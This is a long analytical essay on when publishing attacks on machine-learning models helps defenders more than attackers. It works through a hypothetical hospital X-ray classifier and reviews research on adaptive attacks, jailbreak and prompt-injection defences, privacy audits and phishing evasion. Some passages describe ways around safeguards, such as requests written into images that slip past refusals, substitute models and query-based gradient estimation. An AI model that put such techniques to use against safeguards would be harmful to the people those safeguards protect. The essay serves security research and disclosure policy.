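In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2001) asks why soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy. He imagines a householder who digs a pit in a path and hides it under leaves. A trespasser may well fall in the first time, but after that he can avoid the pit and tell his friends where it is. A minefield contains many such traps, and a defender who keeps moving them can make every attack resemble a first attack. But attackers can try a firewall or a packaged program repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, so concealing the design protects it poorly.

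He later arranged the problem as a grid. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his 2004 article, lists its two variables and the names of its four cells:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

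Programmers who favour openness assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while the military assumes the opposite. Much attack research on AI probably helps both sides a lot, and this classification alone can't determine which side benefits more.

In an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected in *Re* that an attacker can run any program as often as he needs to. Swire replied that he can't if the program runs on someone else's system and his access is limited. Both situations occur with AI models. Anyone who downloads a chest X-ray model can query it as often as they like, but an outsider may be unable to practise on a classifier that runs only on a hospital's network. Keeping the design secret does more to protect the hospital's classifier, although the attacker may still be able to practise on a substitute model.

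CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on a Princeton blog, adds that cryptographers keep secrets too, but choose them carefully. Randomly generated keys make good secrets because, unlike algorithms, they can vary from place to place and their owners can calculate how hard they are to guess. By that standard, the clipping limit $C$ in private training is a poor secret, because the developer can't change it without retraining the model and can't calculate how hard it would be to guess.

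### Weaknesses that terrorists could use

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) ask when a government should release information that might help terrorists. They distinguish general information, which helps people find weaknesses the government doesn't yet know about, from target-specific information about a weakness it has already found.

Publishing general information speeds up both attackers' and defenders' searches for weaknesses, so which side benefits more depends largely on who searches better. One example is US-VISIT, the American system for checking visitors' fingerprints. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that a known terrorist could evade the system by reducing the quality of his prints. They also found that taking prints from more fingers when a visitor's prints were poor would fix the problem, even if terrorists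 knew about it. The system's managers had never considered this weakness, so they had not passed the data to outside experts who could have found it. Private sharing works better for information about a specific target, because the government at least knows whose building is at risk.

Releasing target-specific information makes it more likely that terrorists know of the weakness, but it can also make an attack less likely to succeed. In a simplified version of this trade-off, terrorists attack whenever they know of a weakness, and a release makes sure that they know. Let $q$ be the chance that they knew already, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the chances that an attack succeeds without and with the release. Publication then reduces the danger if

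$$a_1 < q\,a_0.$$

If publication prompts defences that cut the success rate from 50% to 30%, it helps defenders on balance only when the chance that terrorists already knew what was published is above 60%. Attackers can also switch to other targets when one is better defended, as Shapiro and Siegel point out, so the effect on one target may overstate the benefit.

They favour openness more than Shevlane and Dafoe do, partly because a government can draw on many more analysts than a terrorist group can. Another reason is that private owners tend to spend too little on protection until the public pressures them. Electricity companies got serious about stockpiling spare parts for substations only after many articles had described the risk. The vendor of a diagnostic classifier may be just as slow if patients bear most of the harm.

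### The factors as one expression

Shevlane and Dafoe do not give a formula. The following is a reconstruction of their argument and not their own:

$$\Delta H = h\,(E-P).$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the change in expected harm over some period, $h$ is the harm per successful attack, $E$ is the number of attacks the release enables, and $P$ is the number that the resulting defences prevent. Each count is a product of the factors above:

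$$E=N(1-p_A)\,u_A\,m,\qquad P=(B+E)(1-p_D)\,u_D\,r\,f\,w.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of would-be attackers |
| $p_A$ | Share of them who would have the knowledge anyway |
| $u_A$ | Share of the others who can absorb and apply it |
| $m$ | Successful attacks that each of these then carries out, before any new defence |
| $B$ | Successful attacks that would happen without the release |
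| $p_D$ | Chance that defenders would have the knowledge anyway |
| $u_D$ | Chance that they can absorb and apply it if not |
| $r$ | Chance that enough people work on the problem to find the best available fix |
| $f$ | Share of attacks that this fix stops where owners install it (zero if there is no fix) |
| $w$ | Share of the threatened systems whose owners install it in time |

The term $u_A$ has to describe only those attackers who would not have the knowledge anyway, because publication empowers only attackers in the Goldilocks zone, who could apply the technique but not discover it. In the example of 100 attackers, 90 could not discover the technique and 20 could apply it. Multiplying 90% by 20% suggests that publication empowers 18 attackers, but the right number is 10, because the 10 who could discover the technique are among the 20 who could apply it.

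The harm per attack multiplies both counts, so it makes a good release better and a bad one worse but can't turn one into the other. A researcher who says only that a failure could kill someone has therefore not yet given a reason to withhold the work. (The expression does assume that the attacks enabled and prevented are equally harmful. If a release enables pranks and prevents murders, each kind needs its own $h$.)

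If $B$ is zero, meaning that nobody would have attacked without the release, the new defences can at best cancel the attacks it enabled, so publication can't reduce harm. Suppose the last five factors of $P$ multiply to one half, meaning that the release leads defenders to stop half of all attacks. Publication then reduces harm only if more than one attack was coming anyway for each one it enables. If defenders stop only a tenth, more than nine must have been coming anyway for each one enabled. How often people already attack such systems therefore matters as much as whether a fix exists.

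### The excuse that someone else would publish

Authors often argue that another group would soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Accepting either claim would raise $p_A$ and make publication look safer. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments and say researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers cannot justify publishing an attack on the grounds that other researchers will publish it. If two groups have found the same attack and each publishes because the other will, the attack becomes public even if both would have preferred to keep it quiet. When two students replicated GPT-2, their success was evidence that malicious people might also rebuild the model, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as independent discovery. But the students' decision to publish could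 not justify anyone else's, because a norm for the whole field could have changed it.

The exclusion seems too strict for work that is already public. A rule can't withdraw papers that have been published, and an attacker who has read them gains only what a new paper adds. Shapiro and Siegel take this into account, and suggest an internet search as one rough test of what terrorists could already know. Shevlane and Dafoe partly answer this objection by arguing that a line of research can become dangerous through small steps. Some critics said that GPT-2 was of little use for propaganda because its text was hard to direct, but later models began to solve that problem by taking a headline as input. This is a good reason to assess a line of research early, but a weaker reason to withhold a tenth paper when nine are already in print.

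A single author also can't decide for the whole field. If a rival will publish the same attack next month, withholding delays both attackers and defenders by only a month. Shevlane and Dafoe's question suits a conference or a funder, whose rules would bind the rival too. An individual author should count what is already public, but should count a rival's future paper only if she has firm evidence that it is coming, because "someone else will publish it anyway" is a convenient excuse and hard to check. She should apply the same rule to attackers and defenders. If she counts the rival's paper as a source for hospitals but not for attackers, she will underestimate the case for publishing.

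### Whether attacks on models have fixes

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that much AI misuse exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection software offers limited help because forgers can test their work against it. When Grover's developers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

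The hospital's classifier is a digital system, the kind Shevlane and Dafoe consider easiest to repair at scale. If the vendor runs the classifier centrally, it can replace the model for every customer at once. Shevlane and Dafoe's main argument therefore gives little reason to treat research on attacks against such systems like research on text generators.

Defenders may have nothing adequate to replace a broken defence with. Adversarial training is only a partial remedy for altered images, and new attacks have got past both smoothing filters and detectors that rely on uncertainty. These weaknesses look "baked into the fundamentals of the system", in the framework's phrase, even though they are in software. Defenders are better placed against membership inference because they can use differential privacy, though this may reduce the model's accuracy and robustness.

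Other published findings are easy to remedy. A hospital that reads Knolle and colleagues can start measuring privacy risk for each patient. After reading Boenisch and colleagues, a developer can add a gradient-free attack to her tests or try a smaller clipping limit. For these findings, $f$ is close to what we would expect for an ordinary software bug, at least where the mistake was in how people tested or configured the model.

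The warning against assuming that software's lessons carry over therefore also applies to attacks on models, but for a different reason than for GPT-2. A second look before release is most needed for papers that demonstrate a practical attack on a weakness nobody knows how to remove.

### Benefits other than security

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security and leaves out every other benefit of publishing science, including economic growth, better lives, scientific progress, scrutiny of how funders spend their money, and cooperation between countries. They therefore offer it as one input to decisions about publication norms. A paper that increases expected harm from attacks may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

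Shapiro and Siegel do include some of these benefits. For instance, people who live near a chemical plant have a claim to know what it stores, whether or not knowing makes them safer. A patient whose scan helped train a model that leaks its training data has a similar claim, but the expression has no term for it. The expression also has no term for what Torp and colleagues learned about how face recognisers identify people, which would be worth knowing even if nobody ever attacked one.

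## What do defenders gain from published attacks?

Published attacks mainly give defenders a test that bad defences fail. Before the hospital relies on a defence, its engineers need to know whether it works, and usually nobody can prove that it does. The best evidence they can get is that someone attacked the defended model and failed, which means little if the attack was weak. Suppose half of all proposed defences are sound and the other half are worthless. If the attack breaks one in ten of the worthless defences, a defence that survives has a 53% chance of being sound. If the attack breaks nine in ten, the chance is 91%.

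### Defences that fell to tailored attacks

Researchers on image classifiers learned this from a long run of failed defences, usually exposed by adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the history. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the 2018 programme of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, essentially the gradient masking that Boenisch and colleagues later found in private models, and each gave way to an attack tailored to it. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, which had been published since 2018.

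Few hospitals employ anyone who could design such an attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lets less specialised engineers run a demanding test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as a ready-made set of complementary attacks with nothing to tune. Many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse when tested with it.

A fixed test can also miss weaknesses, though. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that give a classifier extra "dummy" classes. An ordinary attack succeeds once any wrong answer outscores the right one, and a dummy is the easiest wrong answer to reach. The attack therefore stops at a dummy answer, which does the defender no harm, and misses alterations that would have caused a real misdiagnosis. As a result, AutoAttack and similar tests overestimate how robust these defences are.

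The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which text the model reads for its user contains someone else's instructions. The original papers for most of the twelve reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A standard collection of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an automated search that adjusted its wording to the model's responses succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an attack competition, over 500 participants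 found 265 ways past the first of these defences and 178 past the second.

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they chose to attack, but because they picked the targets, the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. They also gave themselves large computing budgets and deliberately did not study how much effort each break required. Their results show that a determined attacker can get through, but the defences might still stop a casual attacker.

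### A privacy defence under a stronger attack

In experiments by Torp and colleagues, NegLS seemed to limit image reconstruction while reducing robustness only slightly. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, checked whether this result came from the defence or from the way it was tested. NegLS suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows, so they changed the attack and kept the same face recognisers. They replaced the attack's measure of error, in one version with a measure whose gradient does not shrink as the model grows confident, and let the attack take steps ten times as large.

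The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate recogniser identified correctly, for the same large network as before. (Some of the starting figures differ a little from those of Torp and colleagues.)

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% |
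| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

An engineer who trusted the standard attack would have chosen NegLS. Under the stronger attacks, NegLS leaks more than four of the other six defences do, and TL-DMI leaks least. But in the earlier experiments, tiny alterations had cut TL-DMI's accuracy to zero. Every defence still leaks less than an undefended model.

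The measured leak also depended on the recogniser used. For one adversarially trained network, the usual recogniser identified 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a second recogniser, also adversarially trained, identified 90.1% of the same images. A developer who used only the first would have underestimated the leak by about half.

These results also suggest that the trade-off applies to defences like NegLS, which Torp and colleagues had exempted from their claim that robustness predicts leakage. With the stronger attacks and the second recogniser, their original formula fits a wider range of models, including these defences, much better than under the standard test (0.74, up from 0.32, where 1 is a perfect fit). Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without lowering robustness.

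Some developers now attack their own defences before anyone else does. *ATAC* (2025) presents a method that corrects altered images before CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, classifies them. Its developers followed published guidance from Tramèr and colleagues and built two attacks specifically against the method, both with full access to its internal settings. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a worse result for a three-layer defence of systems that look up documents before answering. The detectors in the first layer depended on a single indicator, so an attacker who had only read the published specification could get past them.

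### Auditing a privacy claim

Differential privacy comes with a proof, but the proof is about an algorithm, and the hospital runs code. An auditor can check the code with a membership inference attack, using its false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$ as before. The attack says "member" with probability $1-\beta$ if the record was in the data and $\alpha$ if it was not, so differential privacy requires $1-\beta\le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta$. This rearranges to

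$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

This is the earlier bound with the two error rates swapped, and an auditor can use whichever gives the higher figure. This version tends to give higher figures for attacks that rarely raise false alarms. Suppose an attack catches only 5% of members but wrongly flags just 0.2% of non-members. Its accuracy on a balanced test, the customary measure, is about 52%, which makes it look useless. But it still implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 3.2, enough to refute a claim of $\varepsilon=1$.

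In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues audited open-source code for a training method whose developers claimed $\varepsilon=0.21$. They found that $\varepsilon$ was at least 2.79, a discrepancy the proof had not revealed. Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$, the claimed value meant that one record could make any outcome at most 1.23 times as likely, but the audit showed a factor of at least 16.

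An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it. Suppose an auditor runs the training 1,000 times with a record and 1,000 times without it, and the attack produces no errors. She still can't rule out an error rate of about 0.3% in each direction, so the highest $\varepsilon$ she can establish is a little under 6. If the developer claimed $\varepsilon=8$ and the code was faulty, this audit would not reveal the fault.

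A weak attack can also make a developer overconfident. As Michel and colleagues recount, Jayaraman and Evans found in 2019 that theoretical guarantees were five to ten times looser than the leakage their attacks could demonstrate. A developer might conclude from that gap that the real leak is far below the guaranteed limit, and so choose a large $\varepsilon$. Later auditors narrowed the gap by planting records that were especially easy to detect and by observing each training step, which showed that at least part of it had come from the weakness of the attacks.

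### What a certificate does not tell an operator

Robustness certificates were supposed to end the cycle of defences and attacks, because they rule out a whole family of alterations at once. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. (Cullen also led the work on using certificates to guide attacks.)

Cullen and colleagues' main point is that wrong answers can be certified as well as right ones, and an operator cannot tell from a certificate whether the answer is right or whether somebody has already tampered with the image. Their example is a model that gives every input the same answer with 75% of the vote. If the hospital's classifier reported pneumonia for every scan in this way, with the noise level $s=0.5$ used earlier, each scan would get a certified radius of about 0.34. The radiologist would see a guarantee on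 every healthy patient's wrong diagnosis. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable, actionable information is the *absence* of a certificate.

The certificate also assumes a particular way of measuring alterations. In randomized smoothing the radius usually limits their total size, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. An attacker might instead change every pixel slightly. For an image with $d$ pixel values, a certified radius $r$ then rules out only changes of less than

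$$\frac{r}{\sqrt d}$$

per pixel. For the earlier radius of 0.64, on a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, that comes to about 0.003 of the brightness range, which is less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Larger changes might or might not fool the model, and the certificate is silent about them. It is also unlikely to cover an image that the attacker has rotated or shifted.

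An operator who hears "certified" or "guaranteed" may decide that no other protection is needed. Cullen and colleagues worry about this particularly when people without technical training rely on the claim, and they warn of "security theater". They accept, to a point, the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit.

That last judgement is hard to assess because they offer no study of how operators behave, and they say that academics lack easy access to the way organisations manage security risks. Their mathematical points don't depend on the judgement. A hospital that has read them would at least ask its vendor which alterations the certificate covers, and would keep other checks in place.

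### Carlini's case for openness, and Google DeepMind's rules

Most of these gains came from people who attacked somebody else's defence and published the result. Carlini (2025), who worked on several of the studies above, writes in *Career Update* that "the science of security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default". He argues that researchers do not yet know how to make these systems safe, that they have limited time to find out, and that no one organisation can do it alone, so they must learn from each other.

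The history of broken defences supports Carlini, since developers who test their own defences often miss weaknesses that outsiders find. But his premises mainly show that researchers need to share their results with other researchers. Sharing with a vetted group might provide some of the benefit while keeping the details from attackers, but it would leave out people nobody thought to invite, such as the hospital's engineers. "By default" allows for exceptions, and Carlini does not say which ones he would accept.

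He made the argument while explaining why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that its leadership did not share his beliefs about publication, that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He declined to describe specific disputes. He said he was joining Anthropic for a year because, as far as he could tell, people there saw safety research as something to publish rather than as a competitive advantage. He added that he had received some special treatment and did not completely trust any company.

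A month later the Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's publication rules, citing seven current and former scientists. Other outlets' accounts are all based on that report. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company could hold certain papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind had blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions unpublished work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work that showed Google's own models performing worse. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs an AI startup, predicted that researchers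 across industries would lose access to valuable work.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said that it still shared a great deal of research and was balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests. Some evidence supports the company, since several of its researchers helped break the twelve language-model defences in a paper that appeared six months after the press reports. But published papers can't settle the matter, because they don't show how hard it was to get them approved or how many others the company stopped.

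Elsewhere at Google, Venables (2024) had taken a position close to Carlini's. Writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as Google Cloud's head of security, he urged AI vendors to share research on vulnerabilities. His team had found and fixed flaws in Google's own AI platform, then found similar ones at another large cloud provider and reported them. He argued that if a vendor keeps a repaired flaw secret, the same flaw may remain elsewhere. His advice concerns flaws that someone has already fixed, so it offers little guidance on weaknesses with no known fix.

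Employment contracts can also discourage disclosure. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in autumn 2026 some of Google DeepMind's British staff objected to a clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. An executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. Google dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but did not change existing contracts. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The clause covers criticism, not research papers, but a former employee might well hesitate before publishing an attack on a Google product.

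The reported reasons for delaying papers did not include the risk that an attacker might misuse them. The dispute is mostly about commercial secrecy, so it is weak evidence on whether withholding attack knowledge makes anyone safer.

### Attacks that protect people from a system

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that the people who need protection are sometimes those a model is used on, rather than those who run it. A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and engineers would call both attackers. A photographer could slightly alter her pictures of a protest before posting them, so that the police could not identify the participants automatically. Someone who suspects that a company trained its face recognition system on his photographs could use membership inference to look for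 evidence, and perhaps sue. People refused a loan might attack the lender's model to learn whether it used their race or gender.

The hospital's patients could be in a similar position. A patient who wants to know whether the hospital trained its model on her scan already has the scan, the one thing an outside attacker finds hard to get. The attack would give her only a probability, though. That probability might justify a formal request to the hospital, but a court would probably want more evidence.

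Albert and colleagues also describe how publication could backfire on protesters. They imagine a government that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. When people wear masks, the government adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. When they switch to clothing that confuses the software, it uses a published toolkit to harden its system. Finally it gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which is more invasive. They admit that the scenario is partly speculative, but every technique in it existed when they wrote. They recommend that vendors refuse to harden systems for customers who would use them against dissidents, but concede that such voluntary rules have a poor record in the spyware trade.

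Their examples show that attacks *could* protect people, but they do not measure how often this happens. An alteration designed for one recogniser may fail on the one the police use, and the photographer has no way to find out. Still, the examples give a reason not to count every successful attack as a harm. In the expression $\Delta H=h(E-P)$, an attack that shields a peaceful protester would need a negative $h$.

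### Findings that nobody uses, and weaknesses that nobody can fix

Even specialists can be slow to act on a published attack. Nasr and colleagues consider language-model defences to be less well tested than image defences were a decade earlier, although the lessons had been published for years. Many developers still test against a fixed list of old attacks. Smith and colleagues also found that adaptive testing had not become standard for defences against image reconstruction. If researchers in neighbouring fields overlook these papers, a hospital with no machine learning staff probably will too, unless its vendor or a regulator acts on its behalf.

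Even an attentive defender has limited options against altered images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training has held up under adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models, and that randomized smoothing usually certifies robustness only against alterations smaller than those a person would fail to notice. According to the paper, no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

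Knowing that its classifier is easy to fool still helps the hospital. It can restrict who submits images, or have a radiologist read every scan as well, which takes up much of the time the classifier was meant to save.

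## How much does publication add to what attackers can already do?

Attackers who can succeed with simple tricks have little use for a research paper. Attackers' actual behaviour is easiest to study in phishing, where criminals copy real companies' login pages to steal passwords. Security companies use machine learning to recognise these copies, so criminals have a strong reason to fool the classifiers, and researchers can collect the pages the criminals build.

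### What phishers do to get past a classifier

Many attacks in the research literature follow a model's gradient towards a wrong answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do the same. According to Apruzzese's slides, they first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then obtained data from a well-known security company's deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand.

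*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of 100 phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The phishers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. These tricks take some knowledge of web pages but none of machine learning.

A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), suggests the same. The researchers ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, then reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. The table covers the four that work by recognising logos.

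| Detector | Misses with a plainly visible change | Of all misses, those with an outdated logo | Misses with a logo close to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 0.8% | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 10.2% | 24.0% |

The visible changes included removing or recolouring the logo and putting the company's name in capitals. Some may not have been attempts at evasion. For example, a phisher who uses an outdated logo may have copied an old page. The detectors are also research models, and there is no evidence that the phishers were trying to evade them.

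Ji and colleagues tentatively suggest that the last column reflects a more sophisticated tactic, and that attackers may be learning to stay under the detection threshold. Of 206 logos they examined that closely resembled real ones but that Phishpedia missed, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83, the score at which the detector declares a match. But a close copy that the detector missed must score below the threshold, and will usually not be far below it, so the same pattern could appear without deliberate tuning.

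Phishers can also keep the classifier from seeing the page, in which case they don't need an adversarial example. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. To analyse them, the team had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a site shows automated visitors a harmless page and shows victims the real one.

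### What Microsoft's testers found

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who belong to the team, list eight lessons from this work, one of which is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests when testers typed them, but often complied when testers put the same requests in an image as text.

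The team gives two reasons. First, gradient-based methods use a lot of computing power and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Second, the model is only one component of a product, so an attacker can combine weaknesses in several components. In one operation, the testers extracted private user data with a chain of handwritten prompts and a script the system generated in response.

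A red team imitates attackers, so its results show which attacks would work, not which ones criminals use. In their red-teaming report, Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the machine-optimised strings of characters that researchers have studied closely. They give no counts, but if they are right, many people who want to misuse these systems choose a method they can copy and paste instead of the published one.

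Someone who can slip an altered X-ray into the hospital's files to fool its classifier could probably substitute another patient's scan instead. This would require no knowledge of the model, although a radiologist who compared the scan with the patient's earlier ones might notice. As long as such a swap is possible, a paper on better adversarial examples adds little to what this person can do.

### What an empty record can show

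Later papers often repeat the finding about real attackers. elShehaby and Matrawy cite it in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, a system that watches a computer network for attacks. They also cited it in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), but noted that intrusion detection was not the original study's main focus. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite it too, but add their own experience. The citations make the evidence look broader than it is, because they all lead back to one team's work. That team presented the work in February 2023, so it doesn't cover what attackers have done since.

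The choice of the 9,000 phishing pages also matters, because the detector was uncertain about all of them. An attacker who optimised a page against the detector, or against a good substitute, could try to make it look clearly legitimate. If he succeeded, the page would not be among the uncertain ones, and no expert would look at it.

An empty incident database is informative only if attacks tend to reach it. Suppose each attack has a chance $r$ of being noticed, understood and reported, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attacks leave no record is

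$$(1-r)^n.$$

If half of all attacks were recorded in the database, the chance that none of five attacks would appear there would be about 3%, so an empty database would be good evidence that there had been very few attacks. If only one in a hundred were recorded, there could be about 300 attacks before the chance of an empty database fell to about 5%.

For phishing pages, $r$ may be fairly high, because companies pay people to investigate them. For altered X-rays it is probably much lower, since a successful attack looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. For membership inference it may be close to zero. The attacker can submit a normal scan, read a normal answer and do the rest of the attack on his own computer. If an insurer then turned a patient down, the patient would have no reason to suspect that a model was involved. The lack of recorded membership inference attacks is therefore almost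 no evidence that they don't happen.

Researchers have also shown that published methods can work against products in use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack that uses recent advances in adversarial machine learning and needs to change only a few bytes in a file. The paper adds that companies now build models into tools that don't appear to contain any machine learning. Criminals may have left some of these tools alone because they didn't know there was a model to attack, so a paper that reveals the model gives them useful information even if the attack method was already known.

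The evidence from phishing suggests that where simple tricks still work, most attackers probably gain little from published gradient methods. That could change as defenders deal with the simple tricks. Ji and colleagues recommend that detectors read the text in a logo as well as compare its shape, which would catch many of the crude changes. They also found that finely altered logos made to fool one detector could fool others, a result phishers would have reason to look up if crude changes such as stretching a logo stopped working.

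### Kerckhoffs's principle

If attackers do read research, a developer might try to protect her model by keeping its design secret. Security researchers have long distrusted this approach. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". Claude Shannon later assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used".

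In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They concede that if a developer installs the best protections available and also hides how the system works, attackers may have a harder time, because they must first work out the design. But when secrecy becomes the main protection, it creates a false sense of security, and decades of experience suggest that closed systems also end up with weaker designs. Hall and colleagues add that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack published, and that someone else may find the flaw if it stays in place.

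The hospital's classifier, unlike a cipher, has no secret key that its owner can replace after a leak. Anyone who obtains the classifier's parameters can search for adversarial examples, and those examples may still fool the classifier after the hospital retrains it.

Some defences of models still meet Kerckhoffs's standard. The guarantee of differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows the training method and has the finished model, provided that the random noise stays secret, so publishing a description of the defence adds little risk for patients. The smoothing filter that Wang and colleagues tried against their noise pattern doesn't meet the standard, because they got past it by designing an attack with the filter in mind. Such a defence depends partly on secrecy, so publishing a description of it can undo its protection.

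The principle is harder to apply than the slogan suggests, because it covers how a developer should build a system but not what she should reveal about one she could not build that way. This gap matters for altered images, against which nobody has a fully satisfactory defence. Hall and colleagues describe transparency as a way of reasoning about what to tell whom, and say that it does not require developers to disclose every detail.

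### Attacking a model from outside

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can exploit the model's inner workings, a black-box attacker has no such details and has to probe the system, and a grey-box attacker has some of them. Sanderson and colleagues also say that developers may need to limit what they disclose because people can exploit it. Hiding the model turns a white-box attack into a black-box one, so the protection it gives depends on how much less effective black-box attacks are.

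An attacker who cannot inspect a model can train or download a substitute that does the same job, make an adversarial example for it, and try that example on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features. The noise pattern built by Wang and colleagues was only somewhat less damaging to Virchow2, which they had not used to design it, so secrecy alone would not have protected that model.

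The other way in is to ask the hidden model questions. If the product reports its confidence, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the model. He makes one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, $h$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ marks the pixel that changes. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so one complete estimate takes about 100,000 queries, and an attack needs many steps. Practical attacks test only a sample of directions, which takes far fewer queries. The Boundary Attack doesn't use the model's confidence scores, so hiding them doesn't stop it.

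The two approaches also work together. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) presents an attack for someone who can only query the target. The attack blurs the gradients it samples and uses a local substitute model. The paper evaluates attacks by whether the alteration survives image compression, whether software can detect it and whether a person can see it. Existing attacks tended to do well on one of these at the expense of the others. A laboratory success rate that ignores all three may therefore overstate what an outsider could do to the hospital, which might compress its scans and have a radiologist look at them.

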